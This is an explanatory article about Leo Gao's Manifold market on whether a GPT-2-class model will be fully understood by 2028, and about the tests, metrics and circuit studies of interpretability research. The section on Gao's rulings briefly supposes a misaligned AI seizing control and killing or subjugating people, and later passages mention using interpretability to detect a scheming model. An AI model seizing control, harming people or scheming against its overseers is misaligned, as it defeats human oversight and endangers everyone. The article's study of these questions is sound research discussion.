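# Leo Gao's Manifold market on whether GPT-2 will be fully understood

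## What the market asks and how it would resolve

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, opened a play-money market on whether researchers will fully reverse-engineer a language model of GPT-2's class by a set date. GPT-2 is a family of text-generating models that OpenAI released in 2019. Reverse-engineering such a model means explaining, in terms a person can follow, how the computations of its internal parts produce its behavior. The market runs on Manifold, a site where users write questions and bet on each other's. Its exact title, closing date and written criteria are unverified, and the best evidence of its terms is Gao's comments on the forum LessWrong. In them, Gao gives 2028 as the date and names no particular model.

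The deadline is also ambiguous. Gao wrote both "by 2028" and "before 2028", which most naturally means that the market closes at the start of that year, about thirteen months after December 2026. If it runs to the end of 2028, researchers have another year.

### GPT-2 and the attempt to understand it

GPT-2 reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, 768 of them in the smallest version. This list is the start of the residual stream, a running total that the later parts of the model read from and add to. The stream passes through a series of layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then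 adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the stream. The MLP processes each position separately, using a few thousand simple units called neurons. If x is the stream as it enters a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step, the heads turn it into y = x + heads(x) and the MLP turns that into y + MLP(y). Because each part only adds to the stream, a head in the second layer can directly affect an MLP in the ninth, and a full account of the model has to include all such connections.

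OpenAI released four versions, which differ a good deal in how much there is to explain.

| Version | Parameters | Layers | Attention heads, all layers | MLP neurons, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | about 124 million | 12 | 144 | 36,864 |
| GPT-2 medium | about 355 million | 24 | 384 | 98,304 |
| GPT-2 large | about 774 million | 36 | 720 | 184,320 |
| GPT-2 XL | about 1.5 billion | 48 | 1,200 | 307,200 |

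Training sets a network's parameters automatically, and nobody chooses what an individual head or neuron will do. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what they do after training. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the aim as turning what a network has learned into algorithms and concepts that people can understand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines the field more practically, as the study of a network's mechanisms in order to reach concrete scientific and engineering goals. In the introduction to an OpenAI paper on sparse networks, Gao and his co-authors set a more demanding goal of fully understanding the algorithms inside. A partial account that helped engineers fix a fault would satisfy the practical definition but would not justify a YES on a question about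 full understanding.

According to the same introduction, a major obstacle is that neurons become active in patterns that match no human concept, so studying them one at a time explains little. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features (patterns of activity that correspond to something a person can name) in a layer than the layer has neurons. Each neuron then takes part in many features.

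### How a Manifold market works

Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded Manifold in December 2021, according to the encyclopaedia article *Manifold (prediction market)*. Users bet in a play currency called mana. From September 2024 until March 2025, they could also bet with a currency convertible to real money.

On a yes-or-no question, a YES share pays one mana if the answer is YES and nothing if it is NO. If the price is 0.20, a trader who thinks the true chance is 30% expects to gain 0.10 mana per share, so she buys, which pushes the price up. An early Manifold help page says a price can be read as a probability because somebody has an incentive to correct it whenever it looks wrong. The company also checks its prices against outcomes. According to a Manifold Markets post on the Effective Altruism Forum, staff group markets by price and count how many in each group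 ended YES, which should be about one in ten for markets priced near 10%. This check tests the site as a whole, so it cannot show that the price of one unusual, long-running question is right.

Manifold Markets was founded on the idea that the person who writes a question also decides the answer, so Gao's intentions matter nearly as much as his wording. In an announcement of the site, Manifold Markets conceded that traders would have no recourse if a creator was dishonest or if they disagreed with the ruling.

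A creator can also resolve a question N/A, which cancels the bets and returns the stakes. Let y be the probability of YES and n the probability of NO, with N/A making up the rest. Someone who buys a YES share at price q gains 1 − q with probability y, loses q with probability n, and breaks even otherwise. The expected gain is y(1 − q) − nq, which is zero when q = y/(y + n), so the price is an estimate of how likely YES is given that the market is not cancelled. Suppose YES has a 10% chance, an ordinary NO 70%, and some upheaval 20%. The fair price is 12.5% if the upheaval leads to N/A and 10% if it counts as NO.

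### Gao's rulings

Readers asked Gao about an AI takeover. One wanted to know whether the market would resolve YES if a misaligned AI seized control, became superintelligent and then solved interpretability for itself, perhaps sharing the answer with some captive humans. He also asked because, in nearly every scenario where he expected a YES, researchers would rely very heavily on AI assistance, so it mattered to him how much of the work an AI could do.

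Gao said the market would resolve YES if the problem is solved, even if AI assistants do much of the work. He had not thought about AI takeover when he made the market, because he considered an AI capable of it by 2028 extremely unlikely. If an AI kills or subjugates everyone before then, the market resolves N/A or possibly NO, though he said the difference would hardly matter to traders who were dead. He would take such an outcome as a bad sign for the research, which would have come too late to help.

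Gao was least sure how the market should resolve if people solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) without interpretability, entered a technological utopia before 2028, and only then came to understand neural networks. His best guess was N/A, because that outcome wouldn't show whether the research is worth pursuing today.

This reasoning is more useful to a trader than the individual rulings, since it suggests how Gao would treat cases that nobody has raised. He seems to ask whether an outcome bears on the value of the research now, and to cancel the market when it does not. He has not settled one fairly likely case, in which AI systems produce an explanation of a model that is too long for any human to take in, and other AI systems check it and answer questions from it. Gao has said who may do the work, but not whether a person has to understand the result.

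### Why he asked, and an objection

Gao said he cared about the market insofar as it showed whether people believe in ambitious mechanistic interpretability, the research direction that attempts to understand whole networks from the bottom up. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, describes a debate between supporters of this approach and supporters of pragmatic interpretability, who prefer to start from safety tasks on which they can measure progress.

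Gao argued for the ambitious side in his essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also from late 2025, for two main reasons. The first was that real understanding makes it easier to tell apart explanations that fit the same outward behaviour, for instance whether a model is scheming. He compared it to finding a fault with a debugger instead of printing out a few values at a time. The second was that future AI will probably look very different from today's, so he wanted knowledge that carries over. People who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

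One participant in the LessWrong exchange doubted that anyone would have a fully understandable model by 2028, but thought the research was worthwhile anyway. Popular tools such as sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activity as a few active features at a time, rest on assumptions about how that activity is organised. Rigorous study of small systems could show whether those assumptions hold, and researchers could then correct their tools, even if nobody ever fully explained a whole model. Gao answered that a prediction market needs a clear cutoff or nobody can resolve it, and invited the objector to open a different market on what he cared about. The objector replied that he had no interest in prediction markets. He worried that people who think full understanding is impossible often treat that as a reason to drop rigorous work altogether, and he had thought Gao was using the market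 that way.

Gao is right that "useful abstractions came out of it" would make a poor resolution criterion. The objector is also right that a low price would be little evidence of whether the research deserves effort. Gao's own essay supports the objector's point. In it, Gao grants that full understanding may not be possible and defends the work as a big bet with a big payoff. Such a bet can be worth making at a 5% chance of success. One commenter on the essay would call a research agenda promising if it could lead somewhere given ten years of effort and perhaps a great deal of AI labour. That horizon runs well past 2028, so traders could agree with the commenter and still bet NO.

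### What the wording has to settle

The largest ambiguity is which model must be understood. On a strict reading, it is GPT-2 itself, with the parameters OpenAI fixed in 2019, when nobody was trying to make them interpretable. On a looser reading, understanding a new model of equal ability would be enough, and its makers could train it from the start to be easy to explain.

Gao's recent research takes the second route. His team trains models with most of their weights set to zero, so that few parts connect. In the essay, he wrote that an interpretable GPT-1, the predecessor of GPT-2, would teach researchers how to "create the interpretable GPT-2". The word "create" implies a new model. Posting on LessWrong as leogao, he also said it would be super valuable if aliens handed over an interpretable GPT-3 or GPT-4, even without instructions for making another. Someone who holds that view has little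 reason to insist on GPT-2's original 2019 parameters.

Some of Gao's remarks point the other way. In the same comments he called the training of new models an unfortunate side effect of his method, and in a short note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he called it a downside that his team tolerates because the results are so clean. In a footnote to the essay, he conceded that new models make comparison with earlier work harder, but guessed that researchers could extend the techniques to existing models. One way he proposed was to tie a sparse model to an existing one on a very narrow range of text, which would explain only part of the original. On balance, his writing suggests that he would accept a new model of equal ability, but this is an inference from essays and comments about research, not from rulings on the market.

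If new models do count, cost probably won't stop anyone. The programmer Simon Willison noted in 2024 that one could train a GPT-2-class model from scratch for around $20. Gao's team estimates that its sparse training is 100 to 1,000 times less efficient than ordinary training, a figure Gao considers pessimistic because they had hardly tried to make the method efficient. Even at 1,000 times, training would cost only about $20,000, if that estimate applies at this scale. The makers would then have to show that the new model matches GPT-2, for example by predicting the same text equally well, and they would still have to explain it.

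Model size matters nearly as much. GPT-2 XL has more than eight times as many attention heads and MLP neurons as GPT-2 small, and interpretability researchers have mostly studied the small version. Traders with different sizes in mind are therefore betting on quite different amounts of work.

How much of the model's behaviour an explanation must cover is harder to pin down. Gao admitted in the essay that the field has no watertight definition of full understanding. A commenter on it considered the obvious definitions and found none satisfactory. He argued that no person could answer every question about the system unaided, because a model absorbs much of the world's detail and no human can hold it all. He thought that giving the person plenty of time for each question would not help, because being certain of an answer means ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might change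 it, which again requires all the detail. That leaves answers supported by good but inconclusive arguments, a standard he saw no reason to call ambitious. He had also grown less hopeful about such arguments in practice, because models show self-repair, where other parts compensate for one that a researcher has removed.

This argument counts against reading "fully" literally. It is a weaker objection to a market, because the creator can choose a threshold below perfection and stick to it. But another commenter on the essay, a mathematician, raised a possibility that makes the threshold awkward to choose. Researchers might find good explanations for many small regions of the data, together covering all of it, and still have no single explanation that holds across every region. Whether that model counts as understood would depend on whether the judge requires a single account of the whole or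 only an explanation for each behaviour.

Gao would resolve the market himself. He knows the subject far better than most people who write questions on Manifold, and he has been candid about the weaknesses of his field's measures, including his own. He also works on the problem he would be judging, so the strongest case for a YES could well come from his own team, and he may see results before other traders do.

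### Kendiukhov's market

Readers can easily confuse Gao's question with *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?*, a Manifold market by another user, Ihor Kendiukhov. Kendiukhov's criteria do settle some of the points above. Only the standard GPT-2 that OpenAI released in 2019 counts, not modified versions or newly trained equivalents. The research community must agree, broadly and over time, that the problem is solved, so one person's judgment or a single paper would not be enough. Kendiukhov listed several signs of agreement, including declarations in papers at leading conferences, recognition on forums and from major laboratories, and benchmark studies in which researchers explain, predict and manipulate the model's behaviour.

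He left other points unclear. He did not say which of GPT-2's four sizes he meant, and his phrase "as originally released" hardly narrows them down, because OpenAI released the small version first and held back the largest for most of 2019. He also gave two standards of understanding, and a trader could reasonably bet on either. His opening paragraph requires researchers to understand most of the model's computations sufficiently well, while his formal definition requires them to understand its operations fully.

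The more serious problem is that his question has no deadline. It stays open until a consensus forms, and he gave no condition for resolving it NO. One trader complained that the title is about what percentage is solved today while the description is about something very different, and suggested renaming the market or cancelling it in favour of a better-structured one. Under the current rules, someone who correctly bets NO never collects and can only sell the position to somebody else. The price therefore mixes guesses about how much researchers understand now with guesses about whether they will ever finish, and neither is a forecast for 2028.

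## How to test whether GPT-2 is fully understood

Most tests of an explanation replace part of the model with the explanation, run the model on text, and measure how much worse its predictions get. The tests differ in how much they require of the explanation, and an explanation can score high on the weakest test even if nobody understands anything about the model.

### Rebuilding the model's activity

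The easiest test uses a sparse autoencoder. Researchers stop the model partway through, rewrite the residual stream as a few active features, rebuild the stream from those features, and run the rest of the model. They then measure the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 3.3 means that the model typically assigned the right token a probability of about 1 in 27.

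To turn the damage into a score, they compare it with the damage from ablation, which here means setting the whole stream to zero:

loss recovered = (ablated loss − substituted loss) / (ablated loss − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 3.3, the loss with the rebuilt stream is 3.5, and the loss with a zeroed stream is 10.0. The score is 6.5 / 6.7, or 97%. Zeroing the stream erases everything the model has computed so far, so almost any reconstruction scores well against that baseline. Despite the high score, a loss of 3.5 may be that of a much weaker model.

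*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) proposed a stricter measure, based on how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss. A judge would train a series of ordinary models on smaller budgets, find the budget that gives the substituted loss, and divide it by the original model's budget. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05 (an assumed figure), a rise in loss from 3.3 to 3.5 corresponds to using (3.3 / 3.5)^20, or about 31%, of the original compute, even though the explanation recovered 97% of the loss. The paper's largest autoencoder for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with it substituted in, GPT-4 predicted only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

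A perfect score on either measure would still not show that GPT-2 is fully understood. Gao and colleagues note that an autoencoder with unlimited features could give every possible state its own feature. It would rebuild the stream exactly but reveal no structure. The substitution also happens at one point in the network, so the layers on either side remain unexplained.

### Running the model from written explanations

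In a harder test, a person or an AI must describe when each feature is active. A separate AI, which sees only the description and the text, predicts how active the feature should be. Researchers then replace the real values in the model with the predicted ones and measure the loss again. A feature that nobody can describe therefore counts against the explanation.

A vague description also makes the model's output worse when the model runs on predicted activity, because it predicts activity where there is none. An earlier automated scoring method gave a high mark to the explanation "stop" for a feature that was active only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The explanation covers every case in which the feature is active, but also many in which it is not.

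In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how well written explanations could predict feature activity in one layer of Pythia 160M, an open model slightly larger than GPT-2 small. They first replaced the layer's MLP with a transcoder, a sparse approximation with 32,768 features, of which 32 are active at any token. Another language model, Llama 3 8B, then read a one-sentence explanation of each feature and rated how active the feature should be from 0 to 10. Even after they rescaled the ratings to match the actual distribution of activity, the loss was about as bad as when they set the MLP's output to zero.

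Most of the trouble came from false alarms. At any token, more than 32,700 features are inactive. A predictor that classifies 99% of them correctly still marks about 327 as active, ten times the number that should be. The actual accuracy on inactive features was around 80%, which means about 6,500 false alarms per token. To keep false alarms down to three, a predictor would have to classify 99.99% of the inactive features correctly. Today's models would probably write better explanations and predict from them more accurately, but they would still have to meet that threshold.

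Newer methods describe the model's whole state instead of listing features. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes natural language autoencoders, in which one language model turns a state into text and another turns the text back into a state. Developers train the two together to make the rebuilt state match the original. The descriptions are readable and informative, but they also contain false claims about the model's input text, and these do not become less frequent with training. A description can therefore be false even when the rebuilt state closely matches the original.

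Even accurate descriptions would only cover when features are active. They would leave open how the model computes one feature from another.

### Keeping only the circuit

A circuit is a claim that certain parts of the model, connected in a certain way, produce a behaviour. To test it, researchers keep the circuit running, ablate everything else, and check whether the behaviour remains. The best-studied example in GPT-2 small is indirect object identification. Given "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Ann". The usual score, faithfulness, is the gap between the circuit's logits for the right and wrong names, as a percentage of the full model's gap. Logits are the raw scores a model gives to tokens before it converts them into probabilities.

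The result of an ablation test depends on what replaces the ablated parts. In mean ablation, researchers fix each ablated part at its average activity over a chosen set of text. If they choose prompts like those in the task, the averages still carry everything those prompts have in common, including the fact that a person's name comes next, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. Averages over all training text don't carry that information, so the circuit must also work out that a name comes next.

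Gao, Rajaram and colleagues used the harder version in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). For each of 20 simple tasks in Python code, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 with everything else frozen at its average over the training text. At that loss, the circuit typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%. When they instead deleted only the circuit, performance fell sharply.

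The same paper also tests an explanation without relying on ablation scores, by using it to predict a mistake that nobody had yet seen. The team had concluded that one model tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over all the text so far. If so, a long enough list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list as though it were flat. This prediction would be hard to get right with a wrong explanation. The model did make the mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

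Whichever average we use, each circuit covers only one task. We could have well-tested circuits for 20 tasks and still not understand how the model does anything else, and a weight that does one job in one circuit may do a different job in another. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) avoids this problem by studying one weight at a time. An automated pipeline removes the weight, records where in a large body of text the predictions change, and writes an explanation of when the weight matters. The explanation's score, called recovery, is the share of the weight's effect that it accounts for. The method explained a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but far fewer in ordinary dense models, and GPT-2 is dense.

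### Causal scrubbing

Keeping a circuit intact shows that its parts are enough for the task, but not that they do what the researcher thinks they do. Redwood Research's 2022 method, *Causal Scrubbing*, also tests whether the researcher is right about what the parts do, by swapping pieces of activity that the explanation implies are interchangeable.

Suppose a small network reads three numbers and should answer yes if the first or second is greater than 3. A researcher believes that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D answers yes if either check succeeds. A further part, C, also feeds D, but she thinks that C and the third number are irrelevant. The test works backwards from the answer:

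1. Draw an input at random, say (5, 6, 7). The answer should be yes.
2. If she is right, D's activity on any other input with the answer yes would do as well. Pick one, say (8, 0, 4).
3. On that input, A's check succeeds and B's fails. Take A's activity from another input whose first number is above 3, say (4, 9, 1), and B's from one whose second number is not, say (7, 2, 6).
4. Take C's activity from any input at all. Do the same for the numbers that A and B supposedly ignore.
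5. Run D on this patchwork and see whether it still answers yes.

Repeating this many times gives an average loss to compare with the original. Now suppose A actually checks whether the first number is above 5. The 4 in step 3 makes A's check fail. B's check fails too, and D wrongly answers no. An experiment that only froze C would have missed the error because it would have left A unchanged.

Redwood Research replaces a part's activations with real ones, rather than with zeros or averages, because it is testing the claim that the part carries no relevant information, which is different from the claim that the model would work without it. Zeros and averages can put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use.

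Causal scrubbing also has gaps. An explanation that marks every part of the model as important permits no swaps and passes perfectly, so a judge must also require the explanation to be simple. A false explanation can pass if its parts sort inputs into the same groups as the true one. The full method is also computationally demanding because it treats each path through the network separately. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can go through one of 12 heads or bypass them, then go through the MLP or bypass it. That makes 26 options per layer and 26^12 (about 95 quadrillion) paths in total.

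Gao and colleagues did not run causal scrubbing on their sparse circuits, though they wrote that full confidence would ultimately require some variant of it. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Gao wrote that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest metrics researchers can devise. He thought researchers could still make progress by using the hardest test on which they score above zero, improving, and then moving to a harder one, as his team did when it moved from task averages to averages over all training text. He thought the obstacle was social, because a stricter test makes a new result look no more impressive than an old one, so few people want to publish it. He urged the field to give more credit for rigour.

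The market's outcome could therefore depend on the choice of test. At the end of 2025, a judge who insisted on the strongest metrics would have found no partial success, but one who accepted mean ablation on selected tasks would have found a good deal of it.

### How scores mislead

Two judges who agree on the type of test can still get very different numbers. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which had a reported faithfulness of 87%. They varied whether they ablated whole parts or single connections, whether they replaced the ablated activity with averages or with activity from other prompts, and whether they treated each position in the sentence separately. Depending on the combination, the score ranged from below zero to above 100%.

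The score even depended on whether researchers averaged across prompts before or after calculating percentages. If the full model's gap between right and wrong names is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's gap is 2 on both, averaging the gaps first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Miller and colleagues found that the actual circuit matched the model on average but was far off on many individual prompts, and they advised researchers to report the worst cases too.

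They also studied tiny networks compiled from known programs, so the right circuit should be clear. In one network, a certain connection carries only information about position. Setting the connection to zero destroys that information, which makes it seem essential, but replacing its activity with activity from another prompt changes nothing, because positions are the same in every prompt. So even when the program is known, whether the connection counts as part of the circuit depends on the type of ablation.

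In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether faithfulness scores at least show which of two circuits is better. They made variants of published circuits by replacing some components with the same number from elsewhere. On 100 prompts, they measured each circuit's faithfulness, which is how close its output probabilities were to the full model's. On 100 other prompts, they measured its behaviour, which for most tasks meant how often it gave the same answer as the full model. A misranking is a pair in which the circuit with the higher faithfulness behaves worse.

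Three of the tasks used GPT-2 small: identifying indirect objects, completing a span of years with a later year (Greater-Than), and spelling out acronyms. The table shows the share of variant pairs that faithfulness ranked in the wrong order, for each kind of replacement activity.

| Task | Circuit size | Activity from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 963 connections | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
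| Greater-Than | 235 connections | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Acronyms | 8 heads | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

With zero ablation on the Greater-Than task, choosing circuits by faithfulness picked the better one less often than chance, and the wrongly chosen circuits did worse by about 26 percentage points on average.

The team then compared circuits found by four automated search methods, on these three tasks and a fourth that used a different small model. Even with the gentlest replacement, activity from other prompts, ranking by faithfulness put between 13.2% and 24.4% of circuit pairs in the wrong order, depending on the search method. The errors were mostly small, averaging one or two percentage points of behaviour.

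To find the cause, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs in which the error persisted on new prompts, half from purpose-built models. They left both circuits unchanged and restored the full model's activity on some of the connections outside them. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases, 60 of which needed only about 5% of the eligible groups of connections restored. The search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so the result shows that some restoration usually works, not that any would. It still suggests that circuits depend on surrounding activity that their diagrams leave out. The behaviour measure also has a weakness, because a circuit can give the model's answers by a different mechanism.

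A judge can limit these problems by fixing the ablation, the prompts and the method of averaging before anyone submits an explanation. Otherwise, people who want the market to resolve YES can try different combinations until one gives a good score.

### Whether full understanding is attainable

Some researchers doubt that anyone will ever pass a demanding version of these tests. One is the commenter on Gao's essay who argued that a model holds too much detail for any person to master. He said that even approximate arguments are hard to make in practice, partly because of self-repair and partly because of negative heads, which push against the answer that other heads support.

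Self-repair makes ablation results harder to interpret. If removing a head does little harm, the head may be unimportant, or other heads may have compensated for its removal. To tell the difference, a researcher has to remove heads in combination, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, before counting any neurons. Causal scrubbing reduces the problem by swapping many activations at once, but it can only make swaps that are allowed under the explanation being tested.

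The commenter liked most of the projects labelled ambitious and thought many of them more likely than the alternatives to carry over to future systems, but he disliked arguments that appeal to the rewards of something that is probably impossible. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the company's interpretability team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to the pragmatic approach. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a founder of the field, now thinks its most ambitious vision is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast.

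Gao argues that a field can pursue full understanding without a perfect definition of it. He points out that nobody has a good definition of artificial general intelligence either, yet AI capabilities have advanced quickly with imperfect benchmarks. He expects researchers to find flaws in each new interpretability metric and replace it, as they would in any healthy field. Gao and his colleagues do acknowledge the main risk, which is that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply. That would limit the ambitious programme.

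The comparison with capabilities is a good defence of the research, but it does not help much with resolving a market. Progressively harder metrics can show that understanding is improving, but not that it is complete, and a judge needs a fixed threshold. One option is to require a version of GPT-2 that runs entirely from explanations a team of people could read, and that predicts text as well as a model trained with 90% of GPT-2's compute. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, that allows the loss to rise by less than 0.02. A YES would still be reasonable even though some structure would remain unexplained.

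Such a threshold would be less useful for Gao's wider purpose of finding out whether a model is scheming, because a mechanism that operates only on rare inputs would hardly affect the average loss.

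## How much of GPT-2 has been explained

Researchers have traced a few narrow behaviours of GPT-2 small to specific attention heads and MLPs, and built sparse approximations of all its MLPs. They have come closest to full explanations in models that are far smaller than GPT-2 or that they trained to be easy to interpret.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to". One way to get the answer is to list the names, drop any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. The team found 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that do roughly this:

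1. At the second "Tom", duplicate-token heads look back to the first "Tom" and record where it was. Two more classes reach the same result by another route. Previous-token heads copy information about the first "Tom" onto the next word, "went", and induction heads at the second "Tom" then find "went".
2. At the last word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pick up this signal from the second "Tom" and use it to steer other heads away from the first.
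3. Three name-mover heads, also at "to", therefore look mostly at "Ann" and copy that name to the output.

Two negative name movers instead lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guessed that this reduces the model's loss on wrong predictions by making it less confident. The remaining class is eight backup name movers. When the team removed all three main name movers, the backups took over, and the gap between the two names' scores shrank by only 5%.

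In the full model, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, making the right name about 35 times as probable. With the circuit alone, the gap was 3.10 (87% of the original), making the right name about 22 times as probable.

Wang and colleagues also ran a harder test, which the circuit failed. If a circuit is complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have the same effect. This held when they removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. But when they searched for the combinations that made the two results differ most, the difference reached 3.09, nearly the size of the model's original gap.

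The account also covers only attention heads. The team left the MLPs running throughout, and found that the model can't do the task if every MLP after the first layer is removed. The account doesn't explain what those MLPs contribute or why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

The circuit did lead to a correct prediction. It works by detecting which name is repeated, so repeating both names should cause errors. When the team inserted a sentence that mentioned the right name again, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. The team conceded that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

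Miller and colleagues later made the 87% look less solid by showing how much it changes with the choice of ablation. The score also measures only how the model chooses between two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small got 79.7% of that study's prompts right, whereas in the original tests the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The difference may come from how each study counts success, because a model can rank "Ann" above "Tom" and still rank some third word above both.

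### The greater-than circuit

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied a behaviour that depends heavily on MLPs. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. They scored the model by subtracting the total probability of invalid endings from that of valid ones, and GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%.

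In their circuit, seven attention heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, where the MLPs of the last four layers use it. Two of these MLPs raise the probability of the years after the start year. The final one raises the probability of roughly the next fifty years, which in effect limits the length of the wars the model predicts. To test the circuit, the team gave everything outside it a start year ending in 01, which pushes the model towards wrong answers such as 1715. The score fell only to 72.7%, about 89% of the original.

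How the MLPs compare two years is still unclear. The team examined one MLP closely and found that most of its 3,072 neurons hardly matter. No single neuron makes the comparison, but the ten most important ones make it imperfectly when added together. The MLPs' input arranges start years in numerical order, which could help with the comparison, but removing the dimensions that hold this order barely changed performance. The team could not rule out that the MLPs simply store which years follow which.

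The same circuit explains some of the model's errors. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small uses the circuit and wrongly predicts a year after 1732. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", where a later year would be correct, it doesn't use the circuit and repeats 32. The explanation of this one operation therefore covers only some phrasings.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, looked for both circuits in DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model trained to imitate GPT-2 small. DistilGPT-2 chose the right name only 35.2% of the time, against 94.8% for GPT-2 small, and none of its heads functioned as name movers. It did much better with years, giving valid endings 75% of the probability, against 85.5% for GPT-2 small. One of its heads, which Faumi and Sumanathilaka call a comparison head, closely resembles a head in the original greater-than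 circuit. But Hanna and colleagues had found that such heads fetch the start year and the MLPs do the comparing, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that the two models compare years in the same way. The indirect-object result is clearer, and it shows that an explanation of one model can fail for a closely related one.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A circuit made of whole heads shows where information travels but only roughly what that information is. Sparse autoencoders address this by splitting the residual stream into features. Given the stream x at some point in the model, the autoencoder computes a list of feature activities f, nearly all zero, and rebuilds the stream as x̂ = Wf + b. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² while limiting how many features can be active, for instance by keeping only the k largest.

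Gao still defends the method despite his team's weak result for GPT-4. Posting as leogao, he argued that its features seem closer to a model's real concepts than neurons are, which is surprising for such a crude constraint. Connecting the features is difficult, however. Gao and colleagues note that earlier circuits built from autoencoder features needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections.

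Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trace the problem to the MLPs. A feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response, so following a feature through an MLP means following all of those neurons. A transcoder is trained to imitate the MLP using few active features, by minimising ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖², where x̂ is the transcoder's output. Researchers can then trace connections directly between features instead of through neurons. However, the transcoder only approximates the MLP, and according to notes on a talk by Gao, the errors compound.

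*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a cross-layer transcoder trained on GPT-2 small. Each of the transcoder's features can contribute to the output of its own layer's MLP and every later one. It has 589,824 features, about 79 of them active at a time, and reaches 59% token accuracy, which most likely means how often the model's top guess matched GPT-2's own when the transcoder replaced all the MLPs. The transcoder doesn't replace the attention heads, so even a perfect match would leave them unexplained.

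The team then tried to recover the greater-than circuit. They picked out the most influential features on one prompt, whose start year was 1711, and measured which end years each feature makes more likely. Several features are active just before larger numbers in ordinary text, including prices and percentages, and make larger end years more likely. But one of the strongest raises the probability of end years above 60 almost regardless of the start year, so it would make 1762 more likely as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another affects the answer only when the start year is 1711. One feature makes even numbers more likely after odd ones, and is also active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

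Goodfire found the results less clean than those of the 2023 analysis and suggested that choosing features from many prompts might help. The method identified relevant parts with far less manual work than the 2023 analysis needed, but it explained little more about how GPT-2 makes the comparison.

### Weight-sparse models

Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by training new models, with a design close to GPT-2's, on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

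To find the circuit for a task, they attached an on-off switch to every neuron and channel (a single number that a head or layer reads or writes). They then trained the switches to keep the task loss low while leaving as few parts on as possible. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

The simplest circuit closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, a "detector" neuron is active at any opening quotation mark, and a "classifier" neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the detector to put most of its weight on the opening mark, and it copies the classifier's value from there. A positive value makes a double mark the likely next token, and a negative value makes a single mark likely.

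This explanation is much more fine-grained than the 2022 circuit. Gao points out in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the circuit has over two dozen heads with 64 channels each, while his team explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

Most of each sparse model is still unexplained, however. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. In the circuit that tracks how deeply a list is nested, six channels have 283 connections, and parts the team left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. The team interpreted only three circuits by hand. It chose them because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work. Gao and colleagues acknowledged in their announcement that large parts of the models' computation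 remain uninterpreted. Gao wrote in his essay that randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally much harder to understand than those in the circuits.

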